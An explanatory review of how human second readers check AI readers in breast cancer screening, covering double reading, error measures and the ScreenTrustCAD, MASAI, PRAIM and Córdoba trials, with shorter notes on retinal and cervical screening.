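# Human second readers in AI-assisted medical screening: how often they catch AI errors

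## How screening with two readers works, and what changes when one is a machine

Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms, in the hope that treatment works better early. For breast cancer the test is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, which a reader uses to decide whether the woman needs further tests. The reader can be a person or, more recently, an AI system. Most European programmes have two readers judge every examination, which is called double reading, while the United States mostly uses one. People also check other people's readings in programmes that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, or for early cervical cancer in smears of cells. AI can now do part of the work in all three fields. Whoever installs such a system has to decide what the remaining human readers should do, and then find out whether they catch the AI's errors. This section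 starts with mammography because it shows most clearly how the process works.

### One mammogram, two readers

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists look at each woman's images independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the screen is negative and the woman is invited again in two years. If either gives a 2 or more, the two discuss the case at a consensus meeting and bring in a third radiologist if they can't agree. They then dismiss the case or recall the woman for further tests.

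That extra round of human review is called arbitration, and programmes arrange it differently. In Scotland, a third reader reviews disagreements. In Germany, there is a conference of at least the two original readers and a head radiologist, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Some English centres arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers agree.

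*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 Norwegian women through these steps. Per 1,000 women, both radiologists cleared about 897. The other 103 went to a consensus meeting, 74 because the readers disagreed and 29 because both had seen something suspicious. Radiologists at these meetings dismissed 62 and recalled 41, six of whom had breast cancer.

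A recall is only the first step towards a diagnosis. In the Netherlands, the hospital starts with a physical examination and further imaging, and takes a biopsy (a tissue sample) only if suspicion remains. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) tracked 3,540 recalled women. Fewer than four in ten had a biopsy, and half of the biopsies found cancer.

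A missed cancer is discovered later, if at all, either as an interval cancer, which a doctor diagnoses after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, or as a next-round cancer, which the next screen finds. The Norwegian women had about 2 interval cancers and 5 next-round cancers per 1,000. Not all of these were reading errors, since some tumours grow fast and some don't show on an X-ray. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew where the cancer had turned up could see it on the earlier mammogram in 20 to 25% of interval cases. The delay gives a cancer time to grow and spread. The invasive interval cancers had a median diameter of 19 mm, against 13 mm for those found by screening, and had reached the lymph nodes in 40% of women, against 22%.

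### What the second reader adds

One radiologist overlooks things that another sees. In the Norwegian data, for 23% of the screen-detected cancers, one of the two readers had scored the images as normal. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of routine readings for 805,206 women in England. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised that to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, below the rate of a single reader. The second reader alone caught 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers.

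A second reader finds extra cancers but also raises extra false alarms, which arbitration removes. The Dutch region that Coolen and colleagues studied did not use arbitration and recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. The second reader there raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%.

The benefit is a little less certain than these numbers suggest. In England, the cancers that only the second reader caught were smaller and of lower grade, and some cancers of that sort would never have harmed the woman. The "single reader" in such comparisons also knew that a colleague would look at the same images. Coolen and colleagues concede that radiologists might read differently without a second reader, and this caveat matters more when the other reader is software.

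Two readers also miss many of the same cancers. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed 401,682 English examinations in which neither reader saw the other's decision. Of the 6,856 women who had a cancer at that screen, in the interval after it or at the next round, both readers recalled 47%, exactly one recalled 10%, and neither recalled 43%. If the two readers' misses were independent, both would have missed only about 23%. Much of the gap must come from cancers that nobody could have seen yet, but the value of adding a reader still depends on whether the new one misses different cancers.

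It also matters whether the second reader forms a separate opinion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared English second readers who could see the first reader's decision with others who could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made no measurable difference. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves.

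As of July 2026, the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration. They suggest using AI to support two human readers but advise against replacing double reading with one AI-supported reader. They rate the evidence for both AI recommendations as very low certainty.

### Counting errors in 1,000 women

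American practice supplies a convenient set of figures for the standard accuracy measures. Lee, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, report on 1.84 million ordinary digital mammograms, with a year of follow-up for each. Scaled down to 1,000 examinations and rounded to whole women, they look like this:

| | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
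|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5 | 97 | 102 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 897 | 898 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of women who have the disease, here 6 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, 5 of 6 in the table, or 87.6% before the counts were rounded. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears, 897 of 994, or 90.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, 5 of 102, or about 5%. In Norway, with two readers and a consensus meeting, it was 15%. The lack of a second reader can't explain all of that difference, because nearly a quarter of the American examinations were of women in their forties, whom the Norwegian programme does not invite.

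Low prevalence makes overall accuracy and agreement nearly useless as measures of how well readers perform. A reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99.4% of these women. Quinn and colleagues found that two English readers agreed on 97% of women who had been screened before. Yet among the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, the other reader disagreed more than half the time.

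Measured sensitivity falls as follow-up lengthens, because more missed cancers have time to appear. The American readers' sensitivity was 88% with one year of follow-up, and the Norwegian programme's was 77% with two years of interval cancers counted. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) counted every cancer found over 39 months, including those found in the next screening round, and the sensitivity of two English readers with arbitration was 48%. Because the follow-up periods differ, these figures don't show that the English readers were worse. We can learn very little from a sensitivity figure, for a person or a machine, without knowing its follow-up period.

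### What an AI reader produces

Warren and colleagues tested a Google system on past mammograms from two London screening centres. Its design is a fair guide to how an AI reader works. One part of the software uses the four standard images together to estimate whether the woman has cancer. Another draws boxes around suspicious regions. A third combines the two results to score each box, and the highest score becomes the woman's score. If that score exceeds a preset threshold, the system recommends recall. The human readers saw the recommendation and the boxes above the threshold, but no scores. Other products show a score. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, cases with a risk score of 10 went to the consensus meeting whatever the two radiologists had thought.

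Small changes to the threshold, or operating point, matter. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, tabulate a Danish simulation that paired one radiologist with the same AI product at two settings. At a threshold of 9.57 on the product's scale, the pair recalled 3.36% of women and found 5.53 cancers per 1,000. At 9.71, they recalled 2.71% and found 5.13 per 1,000. The higher setting avoided about sixteen recalls for each additional cancer missed. Technical facts alone can't settle whether that is a good trade. For the London study, the developer chose the operating point using 10,000 past cases from each centre, under rules the research team had agreed beforehand. Whoever sets the threshold before launch therefore partly decides how many errors of each kind reach the human readers.

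The Google system also did not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, as human readers routinely do. It could not process 8.7% of the examinations, including those of women with implants, and these would still need two human readers. A radiologist can argue for a recall at the consensus meeting, but the system can only mark the image with a box. It also often disagreed with the human readers. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, replacing the second reader with AI raised the share of cases in arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4%. These cases take longer. In Bergen, *A randomized controlled trial of digital breast tomosynthesis versus digital mammography* timed an ordinary reading at 41 seconds and a consensus discussion, which requires at least two people, at 2 minutes 12 seconds.

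Sossavi and colleagues distinguish replacing the second reader with AI from triage, in which the AI score determines how many humans read an examination, and from an overlay, in which the AI only marks the images for people who make every decision.

### Two kinds of error, two human jobs

An AI reader can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm by flagging a woman who has none. When the AI replaces the second reader, a false alarm usually leads to a disagreement with the human reader. The case then goes to arbitration, where people look at the marked spot and decide whether to recall her. A miss goes to arbitration only if the human reader has chosen to recall the woman without a prompt from the AI. If the human reader has also cleared her, nobody looks again until she finds a lump or comes back for her next screen.

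The human therefore has two jobs, judging what the machine marked and noticing what it did not, and they differ enormously in how often anything happens. In the London data the AI marked the images of about 70 women without cancer in every 1,000 it read. Anyone reviewing those marks has steady work, with a definite place to look each time. The opposite error is very rare. Of 352 cancers that the programme's own readers had found, the AI left about 20 unmarked, among 45,602 women. A person who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the minimum in the English programme, would meet roughly two such cases in that year, and nothing on the screen would set them apart from thousands of normal images. (The AI also left unmarked about 72% of the interval and next-round cancers, but the human readers had let most of those through as well.)

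Some errors don't fit either description neatly. The system recommended recall for 27% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it put a box on the cancer in only 16%. In the remaining cases it correctly recommended recall but marked the wrong place, and a careful reader who inspects the box and finds normal tissue has good reason to dismiss it.

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine when it flags something, or when it flags nothing, despite visible evidence to the contrary. De Vries and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong AI assessments swayed breast radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced.

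Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely appears. It tends to decline the longer a person works at a task (the vigilance decrement). People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer (the prevalence effect). Both effects are a concern for a reader who encounters two unmarked cancers a year.

### Retinal photographs and cervical smears

In screening for diabetic eye disease, a person or a program also judges an image and refers some people onward. But the grader assigns each eye a stage of disease rather than a yes or no, so an error can be slight or serious. Disease that needs referral is much more common than breast cancer among screened women. It usually advances slowly, and people are screened every year or two, so a later screen can often catch what an earlier one missed. Programmes also tend to give only some images a second reading. In England,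 a second grader sees the photographs in which the first found disease, plus a sample of the rest, so most of the first grader's misses never reach another person.

A single cervical smear slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, of which a handful may be abnormal. A screener searches it under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist, and laboratories re-examine at least some of the slides that the screener called normal. Software in this field often selects the cells or areas that a person then looks at. Someone who looks only at these selections cannot notice an abnormal cell elsewhere on the slide, whereas a reader of mammograms with AI marks still has the whole breast in view.

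## Choosing which examinations humans still read: the mammography trials

Screening programmes usually bring in an AI reader to save radiologists' time, so they must decide which human readings to drop. European researchers have tried four main arrangements in working programmes where two radiologists would otherwise read every mammogram.

| Arrangement | Low AI score | High AI score |
|---|---|---|
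| The AI replaces the second reader | One radiologist | One radiologist, then a consensus discussion |
| The AI score sets the number of readers | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| The AI tags normal examinations and issues warnings | Two radiologists, who may see the tag | Two radiologists, with a warning to one who clears the woman |
| The AI clears low-risk examinations by itself | Nobody | Two radiologists |

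*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which kept the human readers and added a panel review for women whom the readers had cleared but the AI had not. This design did not reduce the amount of human reading.

### Replacing one of the two readers

The ScreenTrustCAD study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm tested replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with AI. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on the study's 55,581 women, screened between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged the examination, two radiologists discussed it, using the AI's scores and marks, and decided whether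 to recall the woman.

Because all three readers judged every examination, the researchers could work out afterwards what any combination of them would have found. This paired design compares the readers on the same women, so chance differences between groups of women can't distort the result. The three readers together led to 269 cancer diagnoses. The two radiologists had flagged 250 of these, and the first radiologist and the AI had flagged 261. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist flagged 8 that the first radiologist and the AI both missed, which accounts for the difference of 11.

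Dembrower and colleagues aimed to show that one radiologist with AI was non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They allowed a 15% relative drop in cancers detected, roughly the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists in earlier Swedish data. One radiologist with AI easily met this standard, finding 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.00 to 1.09. Recalls fell slightly, from 1,629 to 1,556, according to Healthcare in Europe.

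ScreenTrustCAD still didn't fully reproduce screening without the second radiologist. As in the older comparisons of one reader with two, the first radiologist knew that a colleague would read the same images. The radiologists in the consensus discussion also had the AI's information for every case, so the two-radiologist result was not independent of the AI. Nobody followed up the women whom all three readers had cleared, so the study can compare the numbers of cancers found but can't give a sensitivity for either pairing.

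The hospital later replaced one radiologist in routine work. Dembrower said in a company announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News (2024), that the wait for a clinical mammogram had fallen from five or six weeks to zero.

The best evidence on replacing a human reader with AI in the British National Health Service (NHS) comes from old mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women whom five UK services had screened in 2015 and 2016. They counted all 2,001 cancers found over 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first reader.

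They then simulated replacing the second reader. Ordinary human readings fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The study counts one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, so the overall reduction in reader time was 32%.

The simulated pair found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. The gain of 231 is less certain than the loss of 40, because no radiologist in 2015 saw the AI's marks, so nobody knows how many of those 231 women a real arbitration panel would have recalled. The AI marked the actual lesion in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged.

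Kelly and colleagues also ran the system on 9,266 current examinations at 12 London sites, with no effect on anyone's care. With a threshold based on the old images, the AI flagged 11 to 12% of women, while the first human readers flagged 4 to 5%. The team had to change the threshold after about two weeks. In a live service, the extra cases would have gone to the arbitration panel.

Other studies of the swap, most of them simulations, had similar results. Sossavi and colleagues pooled these studies and found that cancer detection was about equal to that of two humans (ratio 0.98) and that the effect on recalls was uncertain (ratio 1.12, interval 0.90 to 1.39).

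### Letting the score decide between one reader and two

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a radiologist read every examination, and the AI was used to choose which ones a second radiologist would also read. It is the only main study here that randomised women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

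*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists were instructed to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

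Hernström and colleagues showed the score first to create a "beneficial bias", expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and to look harder when it was high. MASAI therefore tested an AI meant to influence the human reader, whereas in ScreenTrustCAD the AI and the human reader worked independently until the consensus discussion.

Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, and 262 in the control group, or 5.0 per 1,000. Most of the 76 additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. False alarms were almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

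Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it spares women harm later, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers over two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (93 women).

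The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The non-inferiority margin was a ratio of 1.20, or a 20% increase, and the top of the interval falls just below it. MASAI therefore gives good evidence that halving the reading did not make interval cancers much more common. It does not prove that they became rarer, because the interval includes no change and a modest rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a decrease of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.70. For every 10,000 women, the true effect could plausibly range from seven fewer interval cancers to three more.

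The 12% decrease in later diagnoses in the AI group was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), but much of the coverage missed this. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) credits the AI with the decrease, and *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) calls it significant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 20 mm (38 against 48). Those differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive and did not test them.

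Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers: 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same amount of cancer, yet 65 more cancers were found in the AI group. Some of the 65 are presumably cancers that the control group's next screen will find, in which case the AI arrangement found them earlier. Others may be cancers that would never have caused the woman any trouble. The calculation counts both kinds as successes. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would have been 78%.

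The next screening round should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. Until then, MASAI is best read as showing that this arrangement saved a great deal of work, found more cancer and probably did no harm. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, so a programme that relies on newer readers can't assume the same result when one of them reads alone.

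### Tagging the normal ones and warning about the rest

Germany's PRAIM study is the largest of the group, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the design saved no readings. A system from the company Vara tagged a little over half of the examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist and left most of the others untagged. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the system displayed a warning, showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

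Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use Vara's AI viewer or their usual software, so the study was not randomised. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer.

This caused a problem the researchers had not foreseen, because the "normal" tag was visible in the worklist before the radiologist picked a viewer. Some radiologists went through the tagged examinations quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult cases, and because annotations from different viewers did not display well together at the consensus conference. This moved easy examinations into the AI group and left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The normal tag appeared on 59.4% of examinations in the AI group and 53.3% in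 the comparison group. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have understated how useful the AI was.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the correction, called overlap weighting. The researchers estimated each examination's probability of ending up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then weighted each examination by its probability of ending up in the other group.

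Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 80 of 100 tagged examinations and the usual software for the other 20. Each of the 80 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the 20 a weight of 0.8, so each set counts as 16 examinations. Suppose the same pair used the AI viewer for only 30 of 100 untagged examinations. Each of those 30 gets a weight of 0.7 and each of the other 70 a weight of 0.3, so each set counts as 21. After weighting, the AI group and the usual-software group have the same mix of radiologists and tags. Examinations count most when the radiologists were about equally likely to use either viewer, and little when they nearly always or almost never used the AI.

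The correction changed the results a lot:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with AI, with an interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. The AI group's recall rate was clearly higher before weighting but slightly lower after it. Moving easy examinations into the AI group should have lowered its recall rate, so the higher unweighted rate probably arose because the radiologists who used the AI most recalled more women anyway.

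The result depends heavily on the adjustment, so the method matters. The researchers chose it by testing several on simulated data. They also ran a placebo comparison, in which the AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, although the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The weights account only for the identity of the radiologists and the tag, so they would miss the bias created if a radiologist glanced at a difficult untagged mammogram and then changed viewers. The comparison group wasn't free of AI influence either, since a radiologist who left the AI viewer because an examination had no tag had already learned something about it from the AI.

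The clearest gain was in the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. These abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it does not show how many of the additional diagnoses helped the women who received them. Vara, whose product was being tested, employed some of the researchers.

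### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

AI can tag more than half of all mammograms as normal, so a screening programme might consider leaving those unread. In PRAIM, the gain in detection would have been an estimated 16.7% instead of 17.6% if radiologists had skipped every tagged examination. A group in Córdoba, Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, then tested this approach prospectively and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

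According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women, screened between March 2022 and January 2024. A little over half had ordinary mammograms. The rest had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. In parallel, two radiologists read every examination without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone.

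The AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread by humans and cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, against 198 with standard reading, which raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer, which is close to the programme's usual ratio of recalls to cancers.

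Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate met the test for non-inferiority. It can't have, because recalls rose by 14.8% and the margin was a 5% relative increase. OncoDaily reports this correctly. The rise came from the ordinary mammograms, where detection also improved. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls both stayed about the same.

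The standard readers found 11 cancers among the examinations that the AI strategy had cleared by itself, about one for every 1,800. This is the most useful figure for deciding whether to leave examinations unread. Radiologists made almost 40,000 readings to find those cancers. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which suggests a rate of around one in 1,000 for unread tomosynthesis and one in 5,000 for unread mammograms, though counts this small could easily shift. These figures exclude cancers that both strategies missed. Because every woman went through both strategies, later interval cancers can't be attributed to one or the other.

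MASAI and Córdoba used the same software and differed mainly in how they handled examinations with low scores, which one radiologist read in Sweden and nobody read in Spain. MASAI can't show whether that single reading is worthwhile, since it had no group without one. In the *Lancet* announcement that ecancer reproduced, Gommers, first author on MASAI's final report, says the trial does not support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still read each examination.

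### Routine use and the next trials

Denmark's Capital Region considered going further than Córdoba. In a simulation on 114,421 past examinations, tabulated by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI cleared women with low scores and also recalled those with the highest scores, with no human reading either group's examinations. Detection fell slightly, from 6.9 to 6.8 per 1,000, and recalls fell from 2.5% to 2.1%.

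The region chose a more cautious arrangement for routine use, in which one radiologist reads the examinations that the AI rates as probably normal and two read the rest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a study, apparently of this Danish programme, in which detection rose by 17%, readings fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%. The fall in false positives is much larger than any in MASAI or Córdoba, but the study was not randomised, so other changes in the programme or in the women attending could account for part of it.

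Swedish regions have also begun to adopt the MASAI method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In February 2025, the British government announced another trial, EDITH, which it planned would include nearly 700,000 women. The UK screens women every three years, so no one can fully count EDITH's interval cancers before 2028.

In American programmes, one radiologist usually reads alone, and two American radiologists whom Hall interviewed, Wendie Berg and Amy Patel, said this limits what they can learn from MASAI. PRISM, a randomised trial that American universities announced in 2025, compares a radiologist working with AI to one working without it. The closest existing evidence is from AI-STREAM, a non-randomised South Korean study that found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*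 reports. That review, from September 2026, pooled AI-STREAM with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD but advised against using the pooled result, because the three studies addressed different questions.

### Why the results don't isolate the human contribution

All of these studies measured how many women the whole arrangement recalled and how many of them had cancer. Those are the right measures for a programme choosing between arrangements, but they don't show whether the results came from the software, its threshold, the radiologists, what the radiologists could see or the rules for arbitration.

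MASAI changed several parts of the reading process at once. Radiologists in the AI group saw a risk score, could switch on marks, had a second reader only for high scores and spent less of their time on double reading. Any of these changes might account for some of the 76 additional cancers detected. Detection was 20% higher than in the control group among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and trusting it more, although chance could also explain the increase. Since every examination in the AI group was read by both the AI and at least one radiologist, the trial can't show how either would have performed alone.

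ScreenTrustCAD comes closer, because its paired design includes a result for the AI as the only initial reader. In that arrangement, screening detected 246 cancers from 861 recalls. With the first radiologist added, it detected 261 cancers from 1,556 recalls. The radiologist therefore caught 15 cancers that the AI had not flagged and added 695 recalls, about 46 for each additional cancer. This is a rare direct estimate of what a human reader adds to an AI one, but it covers only part of the human work, because radiologists in the consensus discussion still decided which of the AI's flags led to a recall.

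A cancer missed under an AI strategy isn't necessarily the AI's error. In Córdoba, standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. Eleven were in examinations that no radiologist read under that strategy. The other 13 had scored 8 or more, so two radiologists read them with AI support, but the women weren't recalled.

A high total of detected cancers can hide the fact that the human check has stopped working. In a hypothetical group of 100 women with cancer, the AI flags 90 and the human reader catches four of the ten it missed, for a total of 94. After an update, the AI flags 95, and the reader, who has come to rely on it, catches none of the other five. The programme now finds one more cancer and looks slightly better, although the reader has gone from catching 40% of the AI's misses to catching none.

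## Measuring how often the human corrects the AI

To find out whether a human check works, a programme must compare the AI's judgement on each examination with the decision after the human check and with whether the woman had cancer. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the human corrects. It depends heavily on what the programme counts as an error and how long it waits for cancers to appear.

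### What counts as an AI error

A higher threshold makes the AI raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that had run Transpara, the software used in MASAI and Córdoba, on past mammograms. At a threshold of 3 on Transpara's ten-point scale, the AI raised a false alarm on 72% of examinations and missed a cancer on 0.02%. At 9, the rates were 11% and 0.12%.

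Those miss rates are so low because they are shares of all examinations rather than of cancers. In one Norwegian dataset in the review, the AI missed a cancer on 0.17% of examinations, but these 212 misses were 22% of all the cancers.

A programme also has to decide whether a mark in the wrong place counts as detecting the cancer. In the NHS data that Kelly and colleagues analysed, 336 women later had an interval cancer, and the AI had flagged about 84 of them. It had marked the correct breast in about 74 and the tumour itself in about 49. The software therefore missed about 252, 262 or 287 of these cancers, depending on whether detection means flagging the woman, the correct breast or the tumour.

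Human readers also score worse under the stricter rule. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,258 NHS readers with a Lunit product on a deliberately difficult test set. Scoring by tumour instead of by breast lowered the average reader's sensitivity from 87.5% to 83.2% and the AI's from 88.7% to 87.5%. Scoring by tumour is the better way to judge a human check, because a box on healthy tissue doesn't help the person inspecting it find a cancer elsewhere. But only one of the seven studies that Zeng and colleagues found had looked at where the AI put its marks.

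Researchers determine who had cancer from biopsies of recalled women and years of follow-up for everyone else. Zeng and colleagues include a Spanish study by Raya-Povedano and colleagues in which the AI missed 13 cancers. All were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, so without follow-up the AI would have appeared to miss none.

### Four rates from an experiment in Strasbourg

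The human can correct the first reader's errors by catching a miss or removing a false alarm, but can also introduce errors by dismissing a correct alarm or recalling a healthy woman whom the first reader had correctly cleared. A useful evaluation reports how often each of these four outcomes occurs.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to measure how often the human corrects the AI. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer (95 cancers in all). Five radiologists and an AI product, Breast-SlimView, acted as first readers and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read every case with a first reader's boxes in view. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add their own, and their decision was final.

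A computer randomly assigned half of each second reader's cases to show the AI's boxes and the other half to show a radiologist's. It also randomized whether the second reader was told if the boxes came from the AI or a radiologist. The researchers scored each breast separately, which gave 1,760 double readings (220 women × 2 breasts × 4 second readers).

| What the second reader did | Opportunities | Times it happened | Rate |
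|---|---|---|---|
| Caught a miss | 52 | 20 | 38% |
| Removed a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 49% |
| Dismissed a correct alarm | 316 | 13 | 4% |
| Spoiled a correct clearance | 998 | 55 | 6% |

The second readers caught 20 cancers that the AI had missed but dismissed 13 that it had flagged, and they removed 138 more false alarms than they added. Overall, they corrected 213 of the AI's 446 errors, or 48%, but that single figure doesn't show the errors they introduced or that nine in ten of their corrections were of false alarms.

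The rates also need to be converted to a realistic mix of cases. If they held in 3,000 breasts, 18 of which had cancer, the second reader would catch one missed cancer, remove about 410 false alarms and add about 120 new ones.

The table combines AI and human first readers, and the paper gives no separate catch rate for the AI's misses. The paper's other figures lead to two different estimates. Roughly 184 of the readings involved a breast with cancer and the AI as first reader. About 27 of those cancers remained undetected after the second reading. The AI had marked 13 of them, but the radiologist had dismissed the marks, so both readers must have missed the other 14 or so. The AI's stated sensitivity of 83.6% implies that it missed about 30 cancers, in which case the second readers caught about half. But the paper lists only eight cancers missed by the AI, which would mean about 16 misses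 across these readings, of which the second readers caught perhaps two.

The figures for the AI's alarms are more certain. Second readers dismissed 13 of the AI's correct alarms, about 8%, and none of the radiologists' correct alarms. They also dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications, 46% on small benign calcifications and 21% on benign masses.

### What the randomised comparisons found

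Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Sensitivity was 85.2% with the AI first and 90.7% with a radiologist first, and specificity was 79.5% and 83.6%. The paper's abstract reports the AI-first results as if they were the AI's own accuracy. The AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%, against 84.5% for the human first readers, so the second readers received many more false alarms from the AI.

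After adjusting for whether the first reader had been right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first (odds ratio 2.14, interval 1.45 to 3.15). They interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinised the AI more closely, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The study randomised who read first but could not randomise the kinds of errors each reader made. Of the AI's 304 false marks, 33 were on large benign calcifications and 23 were on tissue where two radiologists could see no abnormality.

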